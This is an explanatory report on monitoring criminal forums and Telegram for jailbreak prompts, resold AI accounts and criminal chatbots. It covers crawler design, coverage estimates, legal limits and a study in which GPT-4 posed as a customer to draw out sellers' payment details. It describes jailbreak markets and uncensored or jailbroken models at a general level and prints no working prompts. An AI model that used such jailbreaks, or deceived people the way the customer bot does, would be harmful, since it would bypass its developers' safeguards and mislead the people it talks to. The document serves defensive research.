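# Monitoring underground channels for jailbreaks and criminal AI services: what threat-intelligence collection can and cannot reveal

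## Underground channels, threat intelligence and the AI goods on sale

Threat intelligence is the collection and analysis of information about attackers, their tools and their plans, for use by defenders. It includes reading the forums, marketplaces and chat communities where criminals trade stolen data, malware and help with fraud. Since 2023, sellers there have also offered three newer goods: prompts that make a chatbot drop its restrictions, access to commercial AI models through other people's accounts, and chatbots marketed to criminals. Analysts look for these goods with methods developed for older ones, such as stolen card numbers. The methods carry over only partly, because a bank can confirm that a card number is real, but nobody can tell from an advertisement alone whether a chatbot will write working malware.

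### What a threat-intelligence team does

The official US definition of threat intelligence, a glossary entry in NIST's *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, is threat information that someone has analysed, interpreted or enriched to give context for a decision. IEEE's overview, *Cyber threat intelligence*, classes a list of malicious internet addresses as data. Intelligence is a judgement about which adversary is likely to attack a given organisation, what techniques it would use, and what to protect first. By the same standard, ten thousand scraped messages that mention a chatbot are data. An analyst who judges that one seller probably holds a working key to a particular company's AI account, and that the company should cancel the key immediately, has produced intelligence.

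Most formal threat-intelligence teams have fewer than four full-time employees, according to SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), which reports a survey of 401 security professionals. SOCRadar's *2026 SANS CTI Survey Report* (2026), a summary by one of the survey's sponsors, adds that 56% of organisations have a dedicated team, and that these teams serve colleagues ranging from the staff who monitor the network each day to the executives who set budgets. A team that small cannot read criminal chat in a dozen languages around the clock, and specialist vendors sell this monitoring as a service. Those vendors also publish much of what outsiders know about the underground. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, an academic study of AI talk on crime forums, warn that security firms have clear incentives to present small experiments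 as a major phenomenon.

### Where the trade happens

A forum is a website divided into boards, which contain threads of posts in chronological order. Some forums are on the open web, while others require Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and they note that such a sample doesn't cover invitation-only groups. Forum accounts build up a history, which helps analysts judge what a seller writes. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes an account with more than 400 posts and 600 positive reactions over four years.

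Dark-web markets work more like shops. Vendors list goods, buyers pay in cryptocurrency, and the market may hold the money in escrow until delivery. Marjanov, Tsuchiya and colleagues observe in *Stayin’ Alive* that the technology that protects these traders also keeps out many less technical customers. Joining Telegram, a messaging app with about a billion users, requires little more than a phone number.

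Telegram has channels, which broadcast one way, and groups, in which many people can write. Ricaldi, Asanache and Allodi (2026), in *TeleHunt*, treat both as "communities" and sort them by access. Anyone can find a public community by searching, a private one requires an invite link, and a vetted one requires an administrator to approve each member. New members can see every earlier message that nobody has deleted, so a collector who joins late can still recover those messages. But Telegram communities form and disappear much faster than forums do.

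Discord, a chat service, divides each "server" into many rooms. People usually join a server through an invite link, or through a public directory if the server is listed there. Administrators assign members roles that determine which rooms they can see and write in, so an analyst who has joined a server may still be unable to see the room where the trading takes place.

| Venue | Who can read | Who can post | What search reaches |
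|---|---|---|---|
| Open forum | Anyone, or anyone who registers | Registered members | Threads on that forum; web search engines reach some |
| Dark-web market | Anyone with Tor, often after registering | Vendors list goods, buyers leave reviews | Listings on that market |
| Telegram, public | Anyone | Administrators in a channel, members in a group | The community's name, through Telegram's own search |
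| Telegram, private | Holders of an invite link | As above | Nothing from outside |
| Telegram, vetted | People whom an administrator has approved | As above | Usually nothing from outside |
| Discord server | Members, as far as their roles allow | Members, as far as their roles allow | Messages in servers the searcher has joined |

The sources in this table that are easiest to collect from are becoming less useful. Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, report that users have noticed large-scale data collection and that useful information has become rare in open forums, often moving to private spaces. AI goods are also offered on mainstream platforms. Flashpoint, a vendor that monitors these venues, reports in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* that most offers of crime-oriented AI appear on messaging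 platforms such as Telegram, followed by Reddit, the code-sharing site GitHub and the text-sharing site Pastebin.

### The three AI goods

The security company ReliaQuest describes a market in AI access that includes jailbreak prompts, discounted premium accounts and subscriptions to "dark" chatbots. It also describes community-made lists of uncensored models and hired help with deepfakes and automated call centres.

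A jailbreak is a prompt or procedure meant to make an AI model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of harmful output, and that no agreed scale exists for telling them apart. In June 2026 the security company ZeroFox reported that a forum user had said cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram channels and bots. A typical seller would promise a text that gets a named chatbot to answer anything, sold at a low price and delivered by bot. The product is a few paragraphs of text, so one buyer can pass it to a thousand others for free.

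Resold access is access to a commercial AI model sold by someone other than its provider, through stolen API keys, shared accounts or relay servers. An API key is a string of characters that a program uses to identify itself to the provider as a paying customer. A relay server passes the buyer's requests to the provider under another customer's account. Sophos describes one seller who offered brokered keys for several well-known chatbots, and another who advertised, in effect, many AI models in one tool, without limits and at good value. Both sellers' accounts were new to the marketplaces, but other users endorsed them. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in accounts for the main chatbot platforms, and many forum users who had hit their usage limits and wanted cheap premium accounts. Some of that demand may be unrelated to any crime beyond the purchase itself.

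A criminal AI service is a chatbot or tool advertised for crime, regardless of which model it uses. Its backend model, the language model that produces its answers, may be a jailbroken commercial model or an uncensored model, meaning an openly downloadable one that somebody has altered so that it rarely refuses. An advertisement from early 2023, which Hughes and colleagues reproduce in altered wording, offers an alternative to ChatGPT for illegal work. It lists permission for criminal requests alongside five features that would be normal in an advertisement for ordinary software: fast and stable replies, unlimited length, privacy, saving to a text file and a choice of models.

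The categories overlap. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found that by the end of 2025 the market had settled around sellers of jailbroken commercial models, with few genuinely independent ones. A single subscription can combine a jailbreak, resold access and a brand name, so two analysts counting "AI goods" may classify it differently. Counting brand names is also unreliable, because many are short-lived rebrands or outright scams, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026). Lin and colleagues, whose *Malla* was the first study of such services, had to test the products to learn what they contained.

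### Precision, recall and base rate

No team can read everything it collects, so software flags the items that look relevant. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that the software flags. The base rate is the share of relevant items in the whole collection. Newcomers tend to underestimate how strongly it affects precision.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 messages concern AI goods, a base rate of 0.2%. A good filter catches 18 of the 20, a recall of 90%, and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, or about 100 messages. The analyst opens 118 flagged messages and finds 18 worth reading, a precision of 15%. If 2,000 of the 10,000 messages were relevant, the same filter would correctly flag 1,800 and wrongly flag 80, a precision of 96%.

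A base rate of 0.2% is realistic. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, searched three forums for 1,124 keywords taken from the names of such models and collected 16,106 listings. A second keyword filter and a manual check left 32, or about 0.2%. Because the original search was already targeted, the share among all posts on those forums would be lower.

Recall is harder to measure than precision, because it requires checking what the filter discarded. Hughes and colleagues had a language model search 97,895 forum threads containing AI-related terms for discussion of AI-assisted coding and hacking. The model flagged 2,603 threads, and the team read them and judged roughly 80% relevant. The team also read random samples of the full collection and found common uses of AI that were entirely missing from the flagged set. The filter appeared to have found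 most of what its instructions described, but those instructions were too narrow to cover these uses.

### From interest to harm

Even a correctly flagged post may prove very little. It can point to interest, supply, sale, use or harm, and confirming each of these requires different evidence.

*Interest* means that someone wants, asks about or discusses the good. A forum post asking whether anyone has tried a jailbreak on a new model, like the one ZeroFox recorded in June 2026, shows only interest. Hughes and colleagues found that conversation about criminal chatbots consisted mostly of requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. Charts of "mentions", such as the one for October 2026 in Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report*, combine discussions with advertisements and so mix interest with supply.

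*Supply* means that somebody offers the good, for money or free, even if the good does not exist. Hughes and colleagues note that scams offering fake access to Claude have clearly increased since January 2026. A count of advertisements therefore measures sellers' activity, and only a test can establish that a product exists and does what the seller claims. A jailbreak posted in full needs no test to show that it exists, because the post contains it, but it may not work.

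*Sale* means that a buyer has paid and the seller has delivered. Released escrow money or a matching payment record is good evidence of this. Reviews are weaker evidence, because sellers can write their own, and audience size is weaker still. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a service using the WormGPT name that was advertised at $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access and had 571 subscribers on Telegram in late 2025. Revenue can't be estimated from that subscriber count, because following the channel was free and its readers may have included journalists, rivals and researchers.

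*Use* means that somebody has used the good for a criminal task, successfully or not. A boast in a forum is weak evidence of use. The provider's records of requests are better evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use Claude for purposes ranging from fraud to surveillance.

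*Harm* means that an identifiable person or organisation has suffered a loss or injury to which the AI contributed. The European Union's code of practice for developers of the most capable models, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, is a good guide to the information needed to establish this. For each serious incident, signatories must record the dates, the damage and the victims, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence of the model's involvement. An underground post seldom supplies more than one or two of these.

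Each step can also happen without the one before it. A criminal can use a free jailbreak that nobody sold, or an ordinary paid account never mentioned on any forum. Buyers can also pay for access and never log in. Advertisements can therefore fall while use rises, or the reverse.

### Who relies on the monitoring

AI developers want warning of weaknesses in their own products. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic states that it pays vendors to look for publicly available jailbreaks relevant to chemical and biological weapons, black markets in jailbreaks, and leaked API keys, especially those of customers it has exempted from some of its filters. The company is also interested in prices, because it offers outside researchers up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across a whole field of dangerous questions, and a criminal market that paid more would weaken that offer. Evidence of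 supply is often enough to act on, but a lack of evidence is harder to interpret. The vendors' attempts to enter private spaces had found no such jailbreak since May 2025, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may have failed to get into the right places. Developers also want to know which of their accounts supply criminal services. Google found that one such service, advertised as an independent model, ran on jailbroken commercial models. The company disables the accounts and projects of those involved.

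Police need to identify people, servers and payments, and to gather evidence that will stand up in court. A Telegram username has become a better lead since September 2024, when the company announced that it would give certain user data to law enforcement. Sales matter more to investigators than discussion, and a seller who takes money for a fake service is still a fraud suspect.

An ordinary company most needs to know whether its own accounts are on sale. Rapid7 points out that a stolen AI account can expose source code, legal drafts and customer data, and that a thief with a hijacked key runs up charges for the victim. One credible advertisement for a key is enough reason to cancel it, even if nobody has bought it. General reports on the criminal AI market are less useful to such a company. In the SANS Institute survey, 79% of security executives gave priority to information about vulnerabilities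 under active attack and 77% to the techniques of specific adversaries. While 91% valued threat intelligence, only 26% said it drove their decisions.

Policymakers ask whether AI is making crime more frequent or more damaging, which is the most demanding question because answering it requires evidence of use and harm. Hughes and colleagues, using forum data up to July 2026, advise policymakers not to panic, but say their study did not try to establish whether anyone had committed a crime with AI. The European code directs developers to look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, but does not list criminal forums.

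## Finding the channels

Nobody has a complete list of criminal Telegram communities. Telegram's search bar returns only a limited sample of the matches for a word, and its programming interface does not reveal which channels link to which, as Aresca points out in *Designing a Topic-Targeted Telegram Crawler*. Collectors therefore start with communities they already know, called seeds. They search the messages there for links, usernames and forwarded messages that lead to other communities, then search those communities the same way. This method, called snowball sampling, can lead from a few dozen seeds to thousands of communities within two weeks. It can also miss whole parts of the market, because it reaches only communities mentioned in those already searched.

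### The steps of a search

Ricaldi and colleagues built TeleHunt to compare search methods, so their paper describes each step in unusual detail. They chose 50 seeds from threads on dark-web forums and 50 from TGStat, an open-web directory of Telegram channels. Takedowns had reduced these to 41 and 45 by the time the tool ran.

A team with no seeds can start from keywords instead. Some Telegram bots and channels work as directories, where a user sends a phrase and receives links to matching communities. *The Imitation Game* (2025), a study of criminals who operate through chat, found its first channels by sending a prepared list of phrases to such directories. Searching by keyword requires no inside knowledge, but it misses sellers who describe their goods in words that aren't on the list.

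TeleHunt reads each community's messages from the previous 30 days. It skips any community with fewer than 30 messages in that period, because a manual check showed that nearly all of these were abandoned rather than new. Software then labels every message as criminal or not, and a community counts as "valuable" if at least 70% of its messages are labeled criminal. The 70% threshold allows for some small talk and ordinary advertising.

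Next, TeleHunt extracts three types of pointer: handles, which are public usernames; invite links, which can open private communities as well as public ones; and forwards, which are messages copied from another community with a record of where they came from. It ignores handles posted in groups because many belong to individual people.

A criminal channel may also point to a news site or a friend's music group, so TeleHunt checks the context of each pointer. It collects the message that contains the pointer, up to five earlier messages by the same author, the message it replies to, and up to five replies. It follows the pointer only if at least half of these messages are criminal. The tool then enters the new community if it can, reads the last 30 days of messages, and repeats the process.

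Ricaldi and colleagues stopped after three rounds because old pointers often fail and each round takes more requests to Telegram. They were still finding new communities. Even in the most repetitive runs, only about 3% of the pointers that reached a community led to one the tool had already seen. In two weeks they found 6,022 communities, of which 3,471 (58%) were criminal. That share is well below the one in their best runs, probably because the total includes runs that also followed pointers from non-criminal contexts.

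TeleHunt did not test thresholds other than 70%. Aresca tested several with a similar crawler, replaying searches through stored Telegram data on other subjects. The crawler continued only through channels where at least a set share of messages was on topic. In data on the 2024 US election, it found 7,371 political channels with a threshold of 20%, 6,943 with 40%, 4,553 with 60% and 2,435 with 80%. The number fell partly because a channel had to pass the threshold to count as political, but the crawler also visited fewer channels overall, 9,115 instead of 13,699. In a second dataset, on video games, raising the threshold from 10% to 30% increased precision from 50% to 85% and reduced recall from 76% to 61%. Criminal communities may behave differently, but a team that copies TeleHunt's 70% rule should expect to miss channels where crime is only part of the conversation.

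### One run in numbers

TeleHunt's most productive setting started from the 45 open-web seeds and followed only invite links found in criminal contexts. The three rounds processed 251, 648 and 4,036 links, or 4,935 in total. Ricaldi and colleagues measure efficiency in four ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: failed pointers per pointer processed | 1,696 ÷ 4,935 | 34% |
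| Discovery rate: new communities per pointer | 2,425 ÷ 4,935 | 49% |
| Yield: valuable communities per pointer | 1,951 ÷ 4,935 | 40% |
| Precision: valuable communities per new community | 1,951 ÷ 2,425 | 80% |

The paper gives the discovery rate as 52% because it averages the rounds instead of pooling them. At the pooled rates, an analyst who opens 100 such links can expect about 34 to fail and 49 to lead to new communities, 40 of them mainly criminal. Seven of the 4,935 links led to communities the tool had already found. The paper does not account for the remaining 807 links, about 16 in every 100. Some may be duplicates, since an owner can create several invite links to one community, and others may lead to dormant communities.

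Other pointer types added little. Following handles as well as links raised the number of valuable communities found from 1,951 to 1,967. Adding forwards raised it to 2,025, but the tool had to process 3,223 more pointers to find those 58 communities. A run that followed handles and forwards but not links found only 94 valuable communities. It found three private communities, compared with 497 in the links-only run, so a collector who doesn't follow invite links will find almost only public communities.

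Open-web seeds also did better than dark-web seeds, which led to 1,145 valuable communities with the same settings. This helps small teams because open-web seeds are easier to obtain.

### Do invite links fail less often?

Ricaldi and colleagues also fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. In this model, the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) are about 90% lower for invite links than for forwards. Yet whole runs that used only links failed more often than runs with handles and forwards. The failure rates were 34% and 24% with open-web seeds, and 41% and 34% with dark-web seeds. The paper does not reconcile these findings.

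One likely reason is that the two results describe different sets of forwards. The runs without links ended early, after only 275 pointers from open-web seeds and 451 from dark-web seeds, and included very few of the forwards found in the much larger runs that used all three pointer types. Forwards in those larger runs failed more often than links. Subtracting the matching runs without forwards gives a rough failure rate for forwards of 71% with open-web seeds and 58% with dark-web seeds.

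The definition of failure may also matter. In the small open-web run, 94 of the 275 pointers (34%) neither failed nor led to a new or known community, twice the share in the links-only run. If many of these were dead ends, such as usernames belonging to people, the failure rates for the small runs are too low. The share of pointers that reached any usable community is a fairer comparison. With open-web seeds, this was 49% for links and 42% for handles and forwards. With dark-web seeds, it was 45% and 27%. Links did better in both cases, but by much less than the regression suggests.

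Differences in the pointers' ages alone cannot explain the conflict. In the regression, the odds of failure rise by about half with each week of age. TeleHunt reads only 30 days of messages, so age could change the odds about fivefold at most, but the estimated gap in odds between links and forwards is ninefold.

The regression also gives similar results for handles and forwards, but adding handles to the open-web links run produced 316 extra pointers, of which only 36% failed, much like the links. The results of whole runs are therefore a safer guide for planning than the 90% figure, and they suggest that between a third and two-fifths of invite links will fail. The reason to follow invite links is the number of communities they reach, including private ones.

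### Searching by hand in twelve languages

Marjanov and colleagues searched for channels for trading stolen data, with people making the decisions that TeleHunt automates. Between August 2024 and August 2025, they repeated the search about every ten days. They entered keywords into Telegram's search box and search bots, looked for Telegram links in an archive of 129 million posts from 40 criminal forums, and collected pointers to other channels from those they had already joined.

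Each round produced more candidates than they could read, so they used three rules to choose. They always examined the 20% of candidates that each source mentioned most often, and every channel with one of their keywords in its public username. Then they picked from the rest at random until ten in a row were irrelevant or already in the collection.

Over the year, Marjanov and colleagues identified about 21,000 candidates, examined roughly half and kept 1,521 channels, about one in seven of those examined. TeleHunt's 80% precision is not directly comparable, because TeleHunt accepted channels involved in any type of crime, while Marjanov and colleagues wanted only those offering stolen data. Their collection includes 155 gateway channels, which mainly link to other channels, often private or new ones. An automatic rule based on message content could easily reject a gateway, because it may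 contain only a single message with a link.

Stopping after ten candidates in a row with nothing new and relevant is practical, but such a run is weak evidence that the search is complete. If one in twenty of the remaining candidates were new and relevant, a random run of ten would contain none of them 60% of the time. Choosing the most-mentioned candidates first also favours established channels over new ones.

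The keywords covered English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish, Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Italian, Greek, Estonian and Dutch, with about 30 terms in English and five in Arabic. Speakers who knew the subject translated the terms, and the team added new ones as it found them. Three of the seven most common languages in the collected messages (Portuguese, Farsi and Indonesian) were not on the list, so pointers and forums can evidently lead to languages that a keyword list leaves out. The data don't show how many more Portuguese channels a Portuguese list would have found. English accounted for about half of the messages in the later part of the period, and for as little as 30% in some weeks.

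Marjanov and colleagues then looked for their channels in three general Telegram datasets, which together contain 208,652 channels. Of the 715 channels that already existed when the newest dataset ended in August 2024, only six appeared in any of the three, so more than 99% were missing. The other two datasets date from 2019 and 2022 and could not have included the most recent channels. Even so, the overlap is so small that a team cannot expect to find this trade by filtering a general Telegram archive.

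### Starting from large English channels

For *DarkGram*, Saha Roy, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2024) took as seeds 4,709 English-language channels with at least 10,000 followers from Telemetr.io, a catalogue of public channels. Two people read each channel's description and ten recent posts, and kept the 339 channels where at least one post showed a type of criminal activity listed in an FBI report. One criminal post in ten is a much looser test than TeleHunt's 70%, so the two studies' counts of criminal communities measure different things.

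The authors chose large channels because these were likely to be well established and have many posts, but they acknowledge that this rule leaves out small and new ones. In Marjanov and colleagues' collection, only a tenth of channels had more than 5,000 members, so a minimum of 10,000 would have excluded over nine in ten. The rule also leaves out private channels, channels in other languages, and groups. In TeleHunt's links-only run from open-web seeds, groups outnumbered channels 1,342 to 1,029.

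Snowball sampling partly corrected this. Saha Roy and colleagues later checked 245 Telegram links that had appeared in their 339 channels, and their software identified 127 of the linked channels as criminal. They also searched public Facebook groups, where 69 of 4,191 Telegram links led to criminal channels. Together, these 196 new channels had a median age of 27 days, compared with 237 days for the original set, and a median of 1,408 followers. Researchers who start from large channels can therefore find small ones, if the large channels advertise them.

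### Estimating what the search missed

The overlap between two separate collections can give a rough idea of how many communities both have missed. Suppose one team finds 300 communities, another finds 200, and 40 appear in both. The first team has found 40 of the second team's 200, or 20%. If it has also found 20% of all the communities that exist, the total is 1,500 (300 / 0.2). The two teams together have seen 460, so about 1,040 remain unseen.

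This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, which biologists use to count animals by catching, tagging and releasing them. The formula is *N* = *n₁* × *n₂* ÷ *m*, where *N* is the estimated total, *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the collections, and *m* is the overlap. With an overlap of only 40, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 1,100 to 1,900.

The larger problem is that the formula assumes every member of the population is equally likely to be caught, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. Telegram communities don't meet this assumption, because almost any search will find a big, heavily advertised channel and almost none will find a small private group. Both teams then find the same easy-to-find channels, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total.

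For example, suppose there are 400 well-advertised communities and 2,000 obscure ones, and each team independently finds half of the first kind and 5% of the second. Each team then has a list of 300, made up of 200 well-advertised communities and 100 obscure ones. About 105 communities will be on both lists, 100 of them well-advertised and five obscure. The formula gives a total of 300 × 300 ÷ 105, or about 860, when the true number is 2,400.

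The same thing happened when researchers measured the early web. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) describes a 1998 study that compared six search engines in this way. The researchers regarded their result as a lower bound. A 2004 reanalysis, which allowed some pages to be easier to find than others, produced an estimate about 2.5 times the original figure.

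The estimate will be too high if one team searches in English and the other in Chinese, because the overlap will be small. Communities that close or change their usernames between the two searches also reduce the overlap, so teams should search at the same time and match communities by Telegram's permanent ID numbers. Both collections must also sample the same population. Putting the 715 stolen-data channels, the 208,652 general ones and the overlap of six into the formula would give nearly 25 million, which isn't a useful estimate because the two collections sample different populations.

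Ricaldi and colleagues had two collections that would suit the method, one from each set of seeds, but they do not report how many communities appeared in both. Publishing that number would take a research team very little work.

A team working alone can estimate how much its searches find by repeating them and comparing the results. Paris and colleagues assume that each search captures a fixed share, *c*, of the pages that exist, and that a fixed share, *α*, of pages survives from one search to the next. A search *k* steps later should then find *c* × *α*ᵏ of the first search's pages again. The team can measure this overlap at several intervals and extend the trend back to an interval of zero, when no pages have had time to disappear. The overlap at that point is *c*. For 15 searches of German university websites between 2013 and 2021, the estimate of *c* was 46%.

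On Telegram, a team would have to rerun the whole search at short intervals. The ten-day rounds of Marjanov and colleagues would not work without changes, because each round looks for channels not yet in the collection. Reusing the same seeds also leads the search back to the same places, which increases the overlap and makes coverage look better than it is.

### What changes for AI goods

No published study appears to have seeded a Telegram search with AI terms, and existing designs are poorly suited to AI goods. Marjanov and colleagues included no AI terms in their keyword list and excluded channels that mainly offer tools, guides or services, which would rule out most sellers of jailbreaks and criminal chatbots. TeleHunt sorts criminal communities into six categories, none of them for AI. A channel of jailbreak prompts would fit best under "tutorials", which contains only two of the 3,471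 communities. A group that swaps jailbreaks mostly for amusement would fail the 70% test and so not count as criminal.

Forum studies give some idea of where to place the seeds. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied a large dark-web forum. They started from its main fraud board, listed the 20 boards that its users mentioned most, and removed general, marketplace and inactive ones, which left nine. They then searched 373,024 posts and comments for 32 AI-related expressions and found 1,102 that matched, or 0.30%. The hacking board accounted for 62% of the matches, and AI terms appeared in 1.04% of its posts and comments. The boards on banks and money laundering together had eight matches.

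Seeds from hacking communities should therefore work better than seeds from fraud or laundering communities, at least for jailbreaks and criminal AI services. Resold access may need different seeds. Hughes and colleagues found that the resale of OpenAI credit formed a separate topic from WormGPT and jailbreaks on the forums they studied. Sundriyal and colleagues left out the marketplace boards, where sellers of accounts would be more likely to advertise. Communities that trade stolen logins are another obvious place to look, since those logins can include ones for AI services.

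Choosing keywords for AI is harder than for stolen cards, because many AI terms are ordinary words. Hughes and colleagues searched their forum archive with 13 terms, including "model", "prompt" and "Gemini", and retrieved 808,526 threads. About 88% of these dated from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so very few of those can have concerned today's chatbots. Sundriyal and colleagues avoided some irrelevant results by narrowing ambiguous terms, for instance searching for "GitHub Copilot" instead of "copilot".

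Searching only for the brand names of criminal chatbots is too narrow. In the same forum data, WormGPT, FraudGPT and three similar names produced 109 matches combined, while "ChatGPT" alone produced 375. Combining the name of a mainstream product with a word for what is being sold, such as "account", "key" or "jailbreak", is more promising. Somebody who knows the local slang needs to translate each list of search terms, and the lists also need to include misspellings. Marjanov and colleagues found that 50 of 1,050 recent channel descriptions used odd characters or spellings to hide their meaning.

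Public sites may be a better place to start than Telegram. Besides the 32 forum listings, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, found by searching seven public directories of AI tools. It reports another 229 applications on GitHub and 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models.

They found these models by a kind of snowball sampling, following the links between related models and datasets. Hugging Face pages often list the model a new one derives from and the data its maker used. Starting from 1,218 known uncensored models and 171 labelled datasets, the researchers trained software to follow these links, and all 84 models in a random sample of the results were uncensored. The total includes ordinary models released without safety training, one of them downloaded more than 19 million times, and many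 of the applications offer erotic role-play, so it is not a count of criminal products.

People who make or share AI goods have good reasons to do so openly. Hugging Face acts against uncensored models only when a user reports them, so their makers have little need to hide. Sellers of web applications need customers and can find them through public directories. Jailbreaks also attract many people with no interest in crime. *Dark LLMs* (2025) reports that one Reddit community devoted to ChatGPT jailbreaks had about 141,000 members. By comparison, the stolen-data channels that Marjanov and colleagues studied averaged 2,600.

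Discord is harder to assess because only members can search a server. TeleHunt extracts only pointers to other Telegram communities, so it misses the links that sellers post to Discord servers, Reddit threads or GitHub pages. A search for AI goods should save and follow those links. It will also need stricter filtering on mainstream sites. In the DarkGram study, 52% of the Telegram links from known criminal channels led to more criminal channels, compared with 1.6% of those from public Facebook groups.

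No published benchmark exists for AI goods, so a team has to test its own seed list. It can leave a few known AI sellers off the list, run the search, and count how many of them the search finds.

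## Getting access and keeping up when channels disappear

After finding a community, a collector has to get in and then keep reading it for as long as it exists. Reading usually requires no contact, but the goods are often available only after a payment or a private conversation, which raises legal and ethical problems that silent reading mostly avoids. Communities also close quickly. Of the 1,282 stolen-data channels whose survival Marjanov and colleagues studied, 1,006 had closed or fallen silent by the end. A team that doesn't record such closures can mistake them for a decline in the trade.

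### What a silent reader can see

A passive collector saves messages but never writes any. This is enough to monitor public communities, and private ones whose invite links sellers have posted on forums or in other channels. In a vetted community, the administrator may approve a request to join, ignore it or ask who the applicant is, and a collector who answers is no longer passive.

In TeleHunt's most productive run, Ricaldi and colleagues found 1,865 public communities and only 70 vetted ones, about 3% of the total. The true share may be higher, because snowball sampling misses groups that never advertise.

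Private channels contain more of the actual goods than public ones. In Marjanov and colleagues' collection, 61% of private-channel messages included a file, compared with 22% of public-channel messages. Many sellers of stolen logins also charge for entry, typically $40 to $70 for a week or $120 to $250 for a month. Buyers often deal with a bot that shows the stock and takes payment.

A collector who reads without posting sees the advertisement, the price and perhaps a free sample, but not the paid channel or buyers' exchanges with the bot. Most channels show how many members they have but don't list them, so the collector can identify members only when they post. Silent reading is therefore much better evidence of what is offered than of what is sold. The collector can copy a jailbreak that someone posts in full, but access to a criminal chatbot usually requires payment, and test purchases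 have their own rules and risks.

### What US law allows

The main reference for American teams is the Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020). It is non-binding advice for private companies that collect information for defence, and it covers only federal criminal law. State, civil and foreign law may be stricter. Its examples are dark-web forums for stolen data and malware, so teams have to work out how the advice applies to Telegram and AI goods.

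In the department's view, a person who reads and saves openly posted messages without replying runs practically no risk of federal prosecution, provided they entered by legitimate means. Using stolen login details or exploiting a software flaw to get in could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. A collector may use an invented name but should not pose as a real person without permission or claim to be a government official.

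The law is less settled on breaking a site's own rules. The department cites two rulings by the same federal appeals court, one that allowed scraping of a public website and another that suggested a site's access restrictions could matter. The advice predates *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court interpreted the hacking law more narrowly. Marjanov and colleagues collected data through Telegram's official programming interface, as did Ricaldi and colleagues. The interface limits how fast a program can send requests.

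Asking general questions adds only a little legal risk, according to the Department of Justice. A post that appears to invite someone to commit a crime adds much more. Investigators watching a forum may not be able to tell a researcher from a customer. The department advises companies to write rules for their staff, have a lawyer check them, and keep records of what staff did and why. It also suggests contacting the FBI or the Secret Service before starting.

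Some forums require newcomers to prove themselves by supplying malware or stolen data. A collector who supplies either may be aiding a crime, and the department advises against giving criminals any accurate information they could use. By the same reasoning, a team should not share a working jailbreak to get into a group that trades them.

Federal prosecutors have not typically charged companies for buying back their own stolen data. If the purchase turns out to include other people's data, the buyer should set it aside unread and contact the police or the owners. Sanctions violations are harder to avoid, because a company can face a civil penalty for paying a sanctioned person even if it did not know who the seller was.

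The department does not discuss API keys, but testing whether an advertised key works means using the victim's account without permission, so it is safer to report the key to its owner or the AI provider.

### Research ethics and stolen data

University researchers often set themselves stricter limits than the law does. Marjanov and colleagues, whose study had ethics approval, did not lie or pose as buyers to get into a group. They bought nothing and stayed out of groups that required payment or a recommendation from an existing member.

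Neither Marjanov and colleagues nor Ricaldi and colleagues asked members for consent. Both teams cite the British Society of Criminology, whose ethics statement permits research on publicly accessible online communities without consent. Whether a private channel counts as public is debatable. Marjanov and colleagues acknowledge that people in closed groups expect anonymity, but argue that the public benefit of the research outweighs the risk to them.

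They downloaded only some types of stolen file, skipped any larger than 100 megabytes, and computed a hash of each download, a short fingerprint that shows when two files are identical. They did not otherwise examine the contents. To sort the messages, they ran a language model on their own computers, so no stolen data went to an outside company. They keep the data on an encrypted server, and other academics can obtain it only under a licence.

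As a result, they cannot say whether the stolen data was genuine. A team studying jailbreaks could relax the rule against reading, because a jailbreak prompt rarely contains a victim's details. The rule should still apply to leaked API keys and to conversations copied from hijacked AI accounts.

### Talking to sellers

Some sellers reveal their payment details only to customers. LURE, the system described in *The Imitation Game*, used a language model to pose as a customer. The sellers in this study offered illicit video chats, which criminals also use for fraud and blackmail, and none sold AI tools.

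The researchers collected messages from 98 Telegram groups and channels and identified 120 accounts that appeared to belong to sellers. Their program opened each conversation by asking about prices. If the seller answered, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the replies in the style of a casual customer, and other software extracted text from any images. The conversation ended when the seller gave payment details or stopped responding. A researcher read every message before the program sent it.

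Of the 120 accounts contacted, the study counts 53 as confirmed sellers. Fifteen of these never answered, eight broke off the conversation and 30 gave at least one payment method. The researchers report this as a success rate of 57%. The same 30 sellers make up 79% of the 38 who replied, or 25% of all accounts contacted. They disclosed 62 payment methods, mostly Alipay, WeChat Pay and the cryptocurrency USDT. About 42% of these details were inside images, where a collector that reads only text would miss them.

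The researchers treat the 30 successes as cases where the seller mistook the model for a person, but the evidence for this is weak. Conversations lasted a median of three rounds, and a seller may send payment details without caring who is asking. In one case, the seller's first replies came from a bot. The study did not test a fixed script or a human researcher for comparison, so it cannot show how much the language model contributed.

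Contact with sellers can still produce payment details, which can show that two accounts belong to the same seller and give police and payment companies something to trace. The researchers also hope to deploy many such bots so that criminals waste time on customers who never pay.

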